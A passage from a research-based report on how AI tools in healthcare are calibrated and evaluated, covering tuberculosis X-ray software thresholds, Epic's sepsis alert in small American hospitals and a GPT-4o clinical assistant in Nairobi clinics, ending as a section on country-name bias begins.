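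### How to set a threshold locally

WHO considers it essential to set a separate threshold for each product, setting and population. It calls this calibration, which here means choosing a threshold, not matching predicted risks to actual ones. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes how to do it.

A programme first decides whom it will screen, because hospital patients, miners and villagers may each need a different threshold. It then X-rays a representative group and tests everyone's sputum. People with low scores must be tested too, because otherwise the programme can't count the cases that the software misses. An online tool calculates the sensitivity, specificity and cost of every possible threshold, and the programme chooses one that suits its aims and budget. WHO also advises programmes to keep checking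 the results afterwards.

The number of people needed depends on how precisely the programme wants to measure sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138 people with tuberculosis. Where 2% of people have the disease, it has to test about 6,900 people to find 138 cases. At $13 per test, that costs about $90,000. Where 0.5% have it, the programme has to test about 27,600 people, which costs about $359,000. WHO acknowledges that the cost may be prohibitive where fewer than 1% have tuberculosis.

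Existing records can make this much cheaper. A programme that already has suitable X-rays and test results needs them for only 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. But the records have to come from people similar to those who will be screened, so a tuberculosis clinic's records are no use for setting a threshold for village screening. A country that has already paid for a national survey, as South Africa has, can therefore set a community threshold for far less than one that hasn't.

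The Stop TB Partnership describes cheaper methods for programmes that can't afford a full study. A programme can start with a rough threshold and refine it with results from successive groups of patients, or change it when something goes wrong, such as too many negative tests. The cheapest method, "set and forget", is to copy a threshold from the manufacturer or a published study and keep it. The partnership doesn't generally recommend this, because it works only if the new population resembles the one the threshold was based on.

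Cheaper sputum testing would also help. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* recommends pooling samples to save money. A laboratory mixes sputum from several people and tests each person's sample separately only if the mixture is positive. This saves the most money where few people have the disease.

### How a programme in Manila chose

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, took an X-ray truck around the neighbourhoods and introduced CAD4TB in late 2022. Before then, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for sputum tests. The team ran the software on the same X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so at a threshold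 of 27 the software would have referred as many people as the radiologists did. The team chose 25 to catch a few more cases.

The laboratory could accept 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. Delays mattered because many residents move around for work, including at the port, and might be gone before their results arrived. In the first two weeks, the software referred 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. MSF also bought two more testing machines over time and hired a technician for each.

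After eight months, the team looked at people who had scored just above the threshold, from 28 to 31. Only 7 of their 473 samples were positive, so the team raised the threshold to 32. On the data collected up to then, the new threshold would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter of the total.

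In total, the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. It found tuberculosis in 4.9% of the people it screened before the last change and 4.2% afterwards. Missing 7 cases in 340 would explain only part of this fall. The rest may be due to chance or to the neighbourhoods the truck visited.

This approach needed no special study, but it can't show how many cases the programme missed, because people who scored below the threshold of 28 had a sputum test only if they had symptoms or a doctor overruled the software. One of the 53 samples from people who scored 24 to 27 was positive, about the same rate as just above the threshold. That is too few samples to settle much, but they give no sign that tuberculosis is rarer just below the threshold.

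Laboratory capacity affected the threshold as much as the disease did. A programme with the same patients but half the cartridges would have had to set a higher threshold and miss more cases. When the threshold proved too low, MSF bought machines, which few local health departments could afford to do.

### Thresholds by age and sex in Uganda

Sung and colleagues tested whether different groups within one population should have different thresholds. They screened 52,835 people around Kampala with portable X-ray machines and qXR, and found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women. People aged 40 and over were almost three times as likely as younger people to have a qXR score of at least 0.1, but about equally likely to have the disease. Their scores were probably higher because older lungs have more scars and other conditions.

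The researchers therefore looked for the score at which about one in 50 tests in each group would be positive.

| Group | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

With these thresholds, the software found an estimated 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. That is about two more of every 100 people with tuberculosis, at almost no extra cost. The gain is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers aimed for one case per 100 tests or included people screened early in the study. They also chose the thresholds and measured the gain on the same people, which tends to overstate how well a method works.

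The change would also affect who gets a test. A 50-year-old woman with a score of 0.8 would be tested under the single threshold but not under the new ones, while a 25-year-old man with a score of 0.5 would be tested only under the new ones. This is defensible if cartridges are scarce, since the man is at least as likely to be ill, but health workers would have to explain it to the woman. Moving the single threshold makes a much larger difference. Lowering it from the manufacturer's 0.5 to 0.1 raised the estimated sensitivity from 79% to 90%, but also raised the share of healthy people who would need a test from 5% to 16%.

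### What a software update does

Developers release new versions almost every year, and a threshold chosen for one version can be wrong for the next. Researchers ran three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from a community screening programme in South Africa. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but the best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20. A programme that moved from the second version to the third but kept its threshold of 47 would fail to send people with scores between 20 and 47 for testing.

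Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't reliably convert a threshold from one software version to another. In figures from the Stop TB Partnership, version 6 of CAD4TB found 97% of cases at a threshold of 50, while version 7 found 90%. At 70, version 7 found more, with 85% compared with 80% for version 6. Results can also vary with the make of X-ray machine, according to *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, so new hardware is another reason to check the threshold.

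An update can also make scores too high for the old threshold. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. With the old threshold of 0.217, the new version found 270 cases instead of 253 but called for 570 (36%) more sputum tests. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with 6 per case before the update. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought cases back to 253 and tests to within about 4% of the original number.

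At that sensitivity, the new version was no better than the old one, although its AUC was slightly higher (0.78 against 0.76). Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving programmes little guidance on what changes between versions. A clinic without a radiologist might not notice an update until its laboratory could no longer keep up with testing.

Most programmes could not afford to repeat a full study after every update, but they may not need to. Codlin and colleagues reset the threshold by running the new version on old X-rays, without collecting more sputum. But their collection included too few people with normal X-rays to set a threshold for routine screening. A programme that has tested people with both low and high scores, and kept the images and results, could use the same method to choose its next threshold for little more than the cost of computing.

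## Prediction models in rural and low-income American hospitals

Small American hospitals that use software to predict which patients will become seriously ill often see too few cases to notice when it works badly. A tuberculosis programme can correct a bad threshold because it sees enough cases to detect the problem. The software doesn't necessarily work worse at small hospitals. The current version of the most widely used sepsis alert scored higher at a hospital that serves many poor patients than at two leading academic centres. But a small hospital may need years to find out how well the alert works on its own patients.

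### How a sepsis alert works

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. Prediction models look for telling combinations of signs in the electronic health record, the hospital's database of measurements, test results and treatments.

The best-known sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, whose records software runs in about half of American hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 using information such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

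The model uses only the data staff have entered, so differences in staffing can make its predictions less accurate. If a busy ward checks breathing every four hours instead of every hour, the model's score may not reflect a change for up to four hours. The scores also depend on how quickly laboratory results arrive. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and a small hospital without a technician on duty at night may wait longer for that count.

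A model's accuracy can also depend on doctors' treatment habits. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate by reflecting the doctors' suspicions. Its accuracy may then fall at a hospital where doctors order antibiotics later or more freely.

Small hospitals often have a patient mix that makes sepsis easier to predict. People with cancer or several other illnesses can have abnormal results without having sepsis, and they are concentrated in large specialist centres. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more such patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

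Hospitals also record sepsis in different ways. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic originally identified cases from billing codes, while outside researchers used clinical signs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three standard clinical definitions at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the current model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Hospitals that count sepsis differently therefore can't compare their results.

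### Intensive-care models in ten hospitals

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained simple models to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They trained each model on records from one of ten American hospitals, using the same number of patients each time, and tested it at the other nine.

Most models ranked patients at a new hospital almost as well as at the hospital where they were developed. The median AUC was 0.80, and the median drop was only 0.02. Some models did better at the new hospital. But for models developed at the hospital with the most patients, where deaths were unusually rare, AUC typically dropped by 0.09. A large hospital is therefore not necessarily the best place to develop a model for others.

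The predicted risks were less reliable than the rankings. They tended to be too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The share of deaths the models missed also differed between minority patients (Black, Hispanic and Asian people) and everyone else. The median difference was 9 percentage points, and neither group was always worse off. A model's AUC gave little indication of the size of this difference.

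Training on several hospitals from one region made the results in other regions more consistent and largely corrected the extreme predictions. The racial difference fell to 4 points. The regional models also had about three times as many training patients, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data. Singh and colleagues chose the ten hospitals with the most data, so the comparison between individual sites excludes the smallest hospitals.

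### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, with one fixed formula for every hospital. Outside tests found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest AUC, which is worse than guessing, came from a study that excluded scores from after treatment had begun. With those scores included, the AUC was 0.62. A review by researchers at Northwell Health put the average AUC at 0.65, TechTarget reports.

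The second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. They compared the health systems using, for each one, the score cutoff that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Type | AUC | Score needed | Specificity | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
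|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | academic centre | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | academic centre | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | six academic and community hospitals | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | safety-net hospital | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, and its AUC was highest at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor or uninsured patients. As with tuberculosis software, a threshold copied from another hospital could fail badly, because the scores needed to catch 60% of cases differed so much.

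MetroHealth's high AUC doesn't prove that its sickest patients get better warnings than Michigan's. Half of its visits lasted about five hours or less, so the emergency department presumably sent many patients home soon after they arrived. A model can easily tell a sprained ankle from sepsis, and such easy comparisons raise the AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

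The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth and 10% at Emory. If these patients count as missed, the alert caught about 42%, 48% and 54% of all cases.

Dutta and colleagues provide rare results from very small hospitals. Mass General Brigham has two critical access hospitals, a federal category for remote hospitals with no more than 25 beds. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 in these hospitals, 0.90 in the group's community hospitals and 0.88 in its academic centres. Sepsis was rarer in the small hospitals (0.9% of visits against 3.9% in the academic centres), so a larger share of their alerts would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

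These results come from favourable conditions. The two small hospitals belong to a rich group that trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past visits, and all four health systems in the other study had also fine-tuned it. Neither study shows how the model performs at an independent rural hospital that can't fine-tune it. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

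Results for other models don't show a consistent rural disadvantage either. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* found slightly lower accuracy for rural patients and for those insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, examined a model that predicts which patients will die or return to hospital within 30 days. The model's AUC was 0.63 at a city hospital in Tennessee, and 0.68 and 0.56 at two rural hospitals in the same hospital group.

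### Which hospitals use and test prediction models

The first detailed national figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 80% used models from the company that supplied their records software.

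Hospitals were less likely to test their models if they had low operating margins, didn't belong to a larger group or didn't build their own models. Critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all. Nong argues that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. Such a model worked well at MetroHealth, which has many poor patients, but MetroHealth had fine-tuned and tested it.

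In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their records software, according to a federal report by ONC (2025). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) puts the share at 81% for urban hospitals, 56% for rural hospitals and 50% for critical access hospitals. It was 86% for hospitals in larger groups and 37% for independent ones.

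Testing had become more common by 2024, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of users testing most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 45% to 57% for bias. Using the same 2024 survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, put the 2024 figures at 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. They also found that a third of users did not consistently test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor their models after introducing them.

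The most recent survey, in 2025, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models. This may not be a fall from earlier surveys, because the questions had changed and the figure includes models outside the records software. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, also separated the effects of different hospital characteristics. Belonging to a larger group raised the likelihood of using predictive models by 24 percentage points, and using Epic's software raised it by 21. Critical access status lowered it by 8 points, and being in a highly deprived area lowered it by 6.

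After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics, an urban location made no measurable difference. Rural hospitals may therefore lag mainly because they are small, independent and short of money. The surveys probably understate the problem, since only about half of hospitals responded, and small, rural and independent ones were the least likely to respond. Statistical weighting corrects for some of this. The surveys also rely on hospitals' own accounts and don't show how thorough the hospitals' tests were.

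It is unclear whether patients are harmed when a hospital doesn't use a sepsis model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model reduced deaths. It compared patients before and after one hospital system introduced the first version, and the apparent drop may only reflect staff recording more mild cases because of the alerts. The model also creates work for staff. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, they would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

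### How long a 25-bed hospital would need

Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, by the definition Epic uses to train the model. If the cases were split evenly and the rate was similar for the rest of the year, each hospital would have about 111 cases a year.

Suppose a 25-bed hospital wants to measure the sensitivity of its sepsis alert, and the true figure is 60%. To measure it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 93 sepsis cases, and to measure it to within 5 points, 369. How long it takes to accumulate that many cases depends heavily on how the hospital defines sepsis.

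| Definition of sepsis | Cases a year | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used to train the model) | 111 | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| Federal disease surveillance | 34 | 2.8 years | 11 years |
| Federal hospital quality reporting | 21 | 4.5 years | 18 years |

The first definition is the quickest to use, but it includes more patients who turn out not to have sepsis. Epic replaced its first model after four years, so a hospital that waited 11 years would probably be measuring a model that was no longer in use. Testing for bias takes longer because each group includes only some of the sepsis patients. For a group that makes up a fifth of them, even a rough estimate would take more than four years under the first definition.

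A hospital can measure how often a sepsis model raises false alarms much faster than how often it misses cases, because nearly every patient is free of sepsis. Each of the two hospitals had about 33 visits a day. If the specificity is about 90%, a hospital that size could measure it to within 2 percentage points in less than a month. It could therefore find out quickly whether its nurses can cope with the alerts.

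Adjusting a model can require even more patients than testing it. Brown and colleagues calculated that each of the two rural hospitals in Tennessee needed records of 15,000 to 16,000 patients to correct the predicted risks of returning to hospital or dying. At their 2024 patient numbers, one would need three and a half years to collect those records and the other nearly ten. The city hospital had about three times as many patients each year as it needed.

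Small hospitals also need someone to do the analysis. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) reviewed research since 2010 and found only 26 studies of AI or the data systems behind it in rural American healthcare. Half mentioned a lack of data or analytic resources. Of the 14 studies of predictive models, only one tested a model's accuracy outside the place where it was developed.

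A small hospital also has little leverage to get help from its vendor. It brings the vendor little revenue, and changing vendors means replacing the records system the whole hospital depends on. Some hospitals don't know whom to ask for help. In 2024, 17% of hospitals using predictive models were unsure who had developed them, up from 1% a year earlier, according to Huang and colleagues.

### Pooled data, vendor reports and shared experts

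Small hospitals could test a model much faster together. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would have about 340 sepsis cases a year by the federal surveillance definition, so they could measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in 13 months instead of the 11 years one hospital would need alone. They wouldn't need to exchange patient records. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results.

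Hospitals whose data are pooled should resemble one another, because a pooled result is an average. When Brown and colleagues combined the data from Tennessee to correct the model's predictions, 88% to 97% of the patients came from the city hospital, so the correction suited that hospital but did little for the rural ones.

Brown and colleagues also simulated the problem with intensive-care records from across the country, grouping hospitals by region and size. They measured how far the corrected predictions were from perfect calibration, which scores 0. The smallest hospitals in the South scored 0.16 with pooled data and 0.77 with their own data alone. For the smallest hospitals in the Northeast, pooling was slightly worse (0.60 against 0.50).

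The researchers also tried adding artificial patients, generated by software to resemble real ones. For the small southern hospitals, the best of these methods scored 0.39, better than using their own data alone but clearly worse than pooling. In the Northeast, real local data worked best for two of the three groups of smaller hospitals. Testing a model's sensitivity also requires real patients, because artificial ones can't show how many real cases the model missed.

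Vendors could help by publishing results for each site. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, which is close to the average Wong and colleagues found but doesn't cover the full range of 0.82 to 0.92. If hospitals agreed to share their results, Epic could report separate figures for critical access, community and academic hospitals. A 25-bed hospital would then have evidence from similar hospitals before switching the model on. The reports would need a common definition of sepsis, because a vendor could otherwise choose the definition that gives the best result.

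Small hospitals still need help interpreting the figures and deciding what to do. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose networks in which experienced hospitals, universities and companies test and monitor models for smaller hospitals. The Health AI Partnership, a group of healthcare and other organisations, has started a pilot. Several co-authors work for hospitals, law firms or vendors, including Epic, that could provide these services, so they may have an interest in seeing the services publicly funded.

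The main evidence for the idea comes from an earlier federal programme that helped medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least partly, compared with 58% of others. The practices that joined may already have been keener to adopt them, so the programme's effect was probably smaller than this gap suggests. Installing records software is also simpler than showing that a model works.

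Gulamali and colleagues warn that if regulators require local testing before they fund such help, small hospitals will have to give up AI tools. That may not be a great loss if the tool is a sepsis alert with no proven effect on deaths, but it would matter much more if the tool had been shown to save lives.

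## A language model assisting clinicians in Nairobi

In 2025, Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during patient visits. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so it could test the tool in months, while a 25-bed American hospital might need years. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in their notes, but a randomised trial did not show that their patients did better. The drop in errors seems to have depended on how Penda adapted the tool and coached its staff.

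### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs whenever the officer finishes a key field in the electronic record and moves on, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). These fields cover the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medicines. The software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

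Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged. Missing vital signs, for example, trigger a red alert.

Njeri was treating a four-month-old boy for what looked like a cold when she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could help because someone had recorded the boy's pulse. It never examines the patient, so it misses whatever the officer doesn't enter.

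### Errors in the notes

Penda tested the tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it took part. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups' records from 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing who had used the tool.

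For visits from 1 March, when Penda began coaching its staff, the table shows the share with an error and how much lower that share was with the tool. The shares are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report. The last column gives the reduction in the month before coaching began.

| Errors in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction | Reduction before coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
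| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

Physicians who reviewed the visit notes found a treatment error in about half of visits, even when the clinician had the tool. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, but they didn't know who had used the tool, so their disagreement probably blurred the difference between the groups more than it created one. A more serious problem is that they could judge only what the clinicians had written. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters versus 490 by the end), and a fuller note can look like better care even if the patient receives the same treatment.

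Both organisations had an interest in a good result. OpenAI sells access to GPT-4o. It also funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Penda built the tool and was already using it. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

They did publish a less flattering result about patients. When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients responded. Patients' opinions are an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

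Penda also reviewed two deaths, one in each group. The model had produced red alerts in both cases. In one, the clinician didn't have access to the tool and couldn't see the alerts. In the other, early in the study, the alerts recommended oxygen for an infant. The software was not yet displaying alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Whether patients did better

A follow-up trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gives stronger evidence about patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed, for instance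 because a patient had returned with the same symptoms.

The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public reports the estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group.

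An adjustment can reverse a result in this way when the groups are split differently across clinics. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool reduces both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If 60% of the AI group but only 30% of the other patients attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it. The real groups were also uneven, with one clinic, Zimmerman, supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other patients.

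The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The physicians also reviewed 2,000 notes, and the odds that the diagnosis or the treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers found no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the care of people with high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and running GPT-4o cost 4 cents.

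The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect, because it began in the same clinics four days after the first study ended. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool. If some of these clinicians then joined the trial's control group, their patients would still have benefited from what the clinicians had learned.

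### The model and the work around it

Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning. It adapted the model mostly through the prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. The prompt summarises Kenyan guidelines, describes local diseases and the clinics' own procedures, and gives examples of problems that should receive each colour. Staff also changed the prompt to stop the model from recommending tests the clinics don't have.

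Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of alerts right. It first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the criteria for those alerts. When dozens of clinicians began using the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, so engineers reworked it to respond in under three seconds on average.

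Clinicians often ignored the model's red alerts. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. From March, experienced colleagues coached the clinicians, and Penda told each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

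Clinicians using the model made 4% fewer treatment errors before the coaching, a difference that could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because the software was also becoming faster and more reliable.

The best evidence of what the model contributes by itself comes from an earlier version of AI Consult, which ran only when an officer clicked a button and had no Kenyan guidelines in its prompt. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which officers had used this version. The physicians judged that its advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. A model trained mainly on text from richer countries therefore already had most of the medical knowledge that a Nairobi clinic needs.

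Some of the model's mistakes were specific to the local setting. It interpreted "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

The reviewers considered 7.8% of the responses potentially harmful, and officers wholly or partly followed 58% of those. Where officers' own first notes had raised a safety concern, those using the tool removed or reduced the risk in only 22% of cases. A check of the most serious cases found that the model's advice had often supported a mistake already in the officer's notes, so the officer could follow it without changing anything. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officers find bad advice more persuasive than good advice.

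GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But a better model alone wouldn't solve the problem of officers not following the advice. In the randomised trial, they fully followed only 20% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts, although the physicians considered 92% of those alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It introduced electronic records in 2017 and reminders based on simple rules in 2019. Within a year of those reminders and other improvements, its adherence to guidelines had risen from the national level of 40% to over 90%. A clinic that bought access to GPT-4o without similar preparation should expect less benefit from it.

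### Physicians who examined the same patients

A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, casts doubt on judging the quality of care from notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked community health workers at two private clinics to examine patients and write a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient, chose the actual treatment and compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

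The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the comments lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

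Academic physicians who only read the notes judged the revised plans much more favourably. For 59 patients whose plans had serious errors or had changed a lot, the academics found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients found an improvement of 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the academics thought it more valuable to treat. The academics may have been right about the long-term risks, or the physicians who had met the patients may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

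Laboratory results provide a check that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. The model led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, but only one added test of each kind was positive. It also led them to drop 30 unnecessary malaria tests. Overall, patients with these three conditions were no more likely to get the right treatment when health workers used the model.

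The results in Nairobi might have been equally modest if physicians had examined the patients there. But the tools also differed. The model in Kano gave feedback only once, after the worker had finished a plan, while AI Consult gives it throughout the visit. The Kano workers also knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, so they may have considered the feedback less carefully.

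### Questions in Kinyarwanda and trained doctors in Pakistan

Language models have done better when answering written questions. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. They found that the models' answers were slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still better than the clinicians', and cost less than a five-hundredth as much.

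This is encouraging for a language with much less written material than English. However, a health worker's question already contains the details that the worker thought important. Speaking to a model instead of typing also risks transcription errors. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test models on recordings of real consultations in two Rwandan districts, which would be a harder and more realistic test.

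In Pakistan, 58 doctors took part in a randomised trial described by LUMS, a university in Lahore. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used ordinary online resources. Because all the doctors had first received 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the model's mistakes, the trial can't show how much the training helped. The score also doesn't measure whether patients recovered.

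### Changing the country in a patient's record

A model sometimes needs a patient's location, as the oxygen readings in Nairobi show, but naming the country can also change its answers for no good medical reason. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) gave two small free models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the records of 284 people in rural Bangladesh and asked which of them had chronic kidney disease. They then repeated the test with 25 other countries in place of Bangladesh, changing nothing else.

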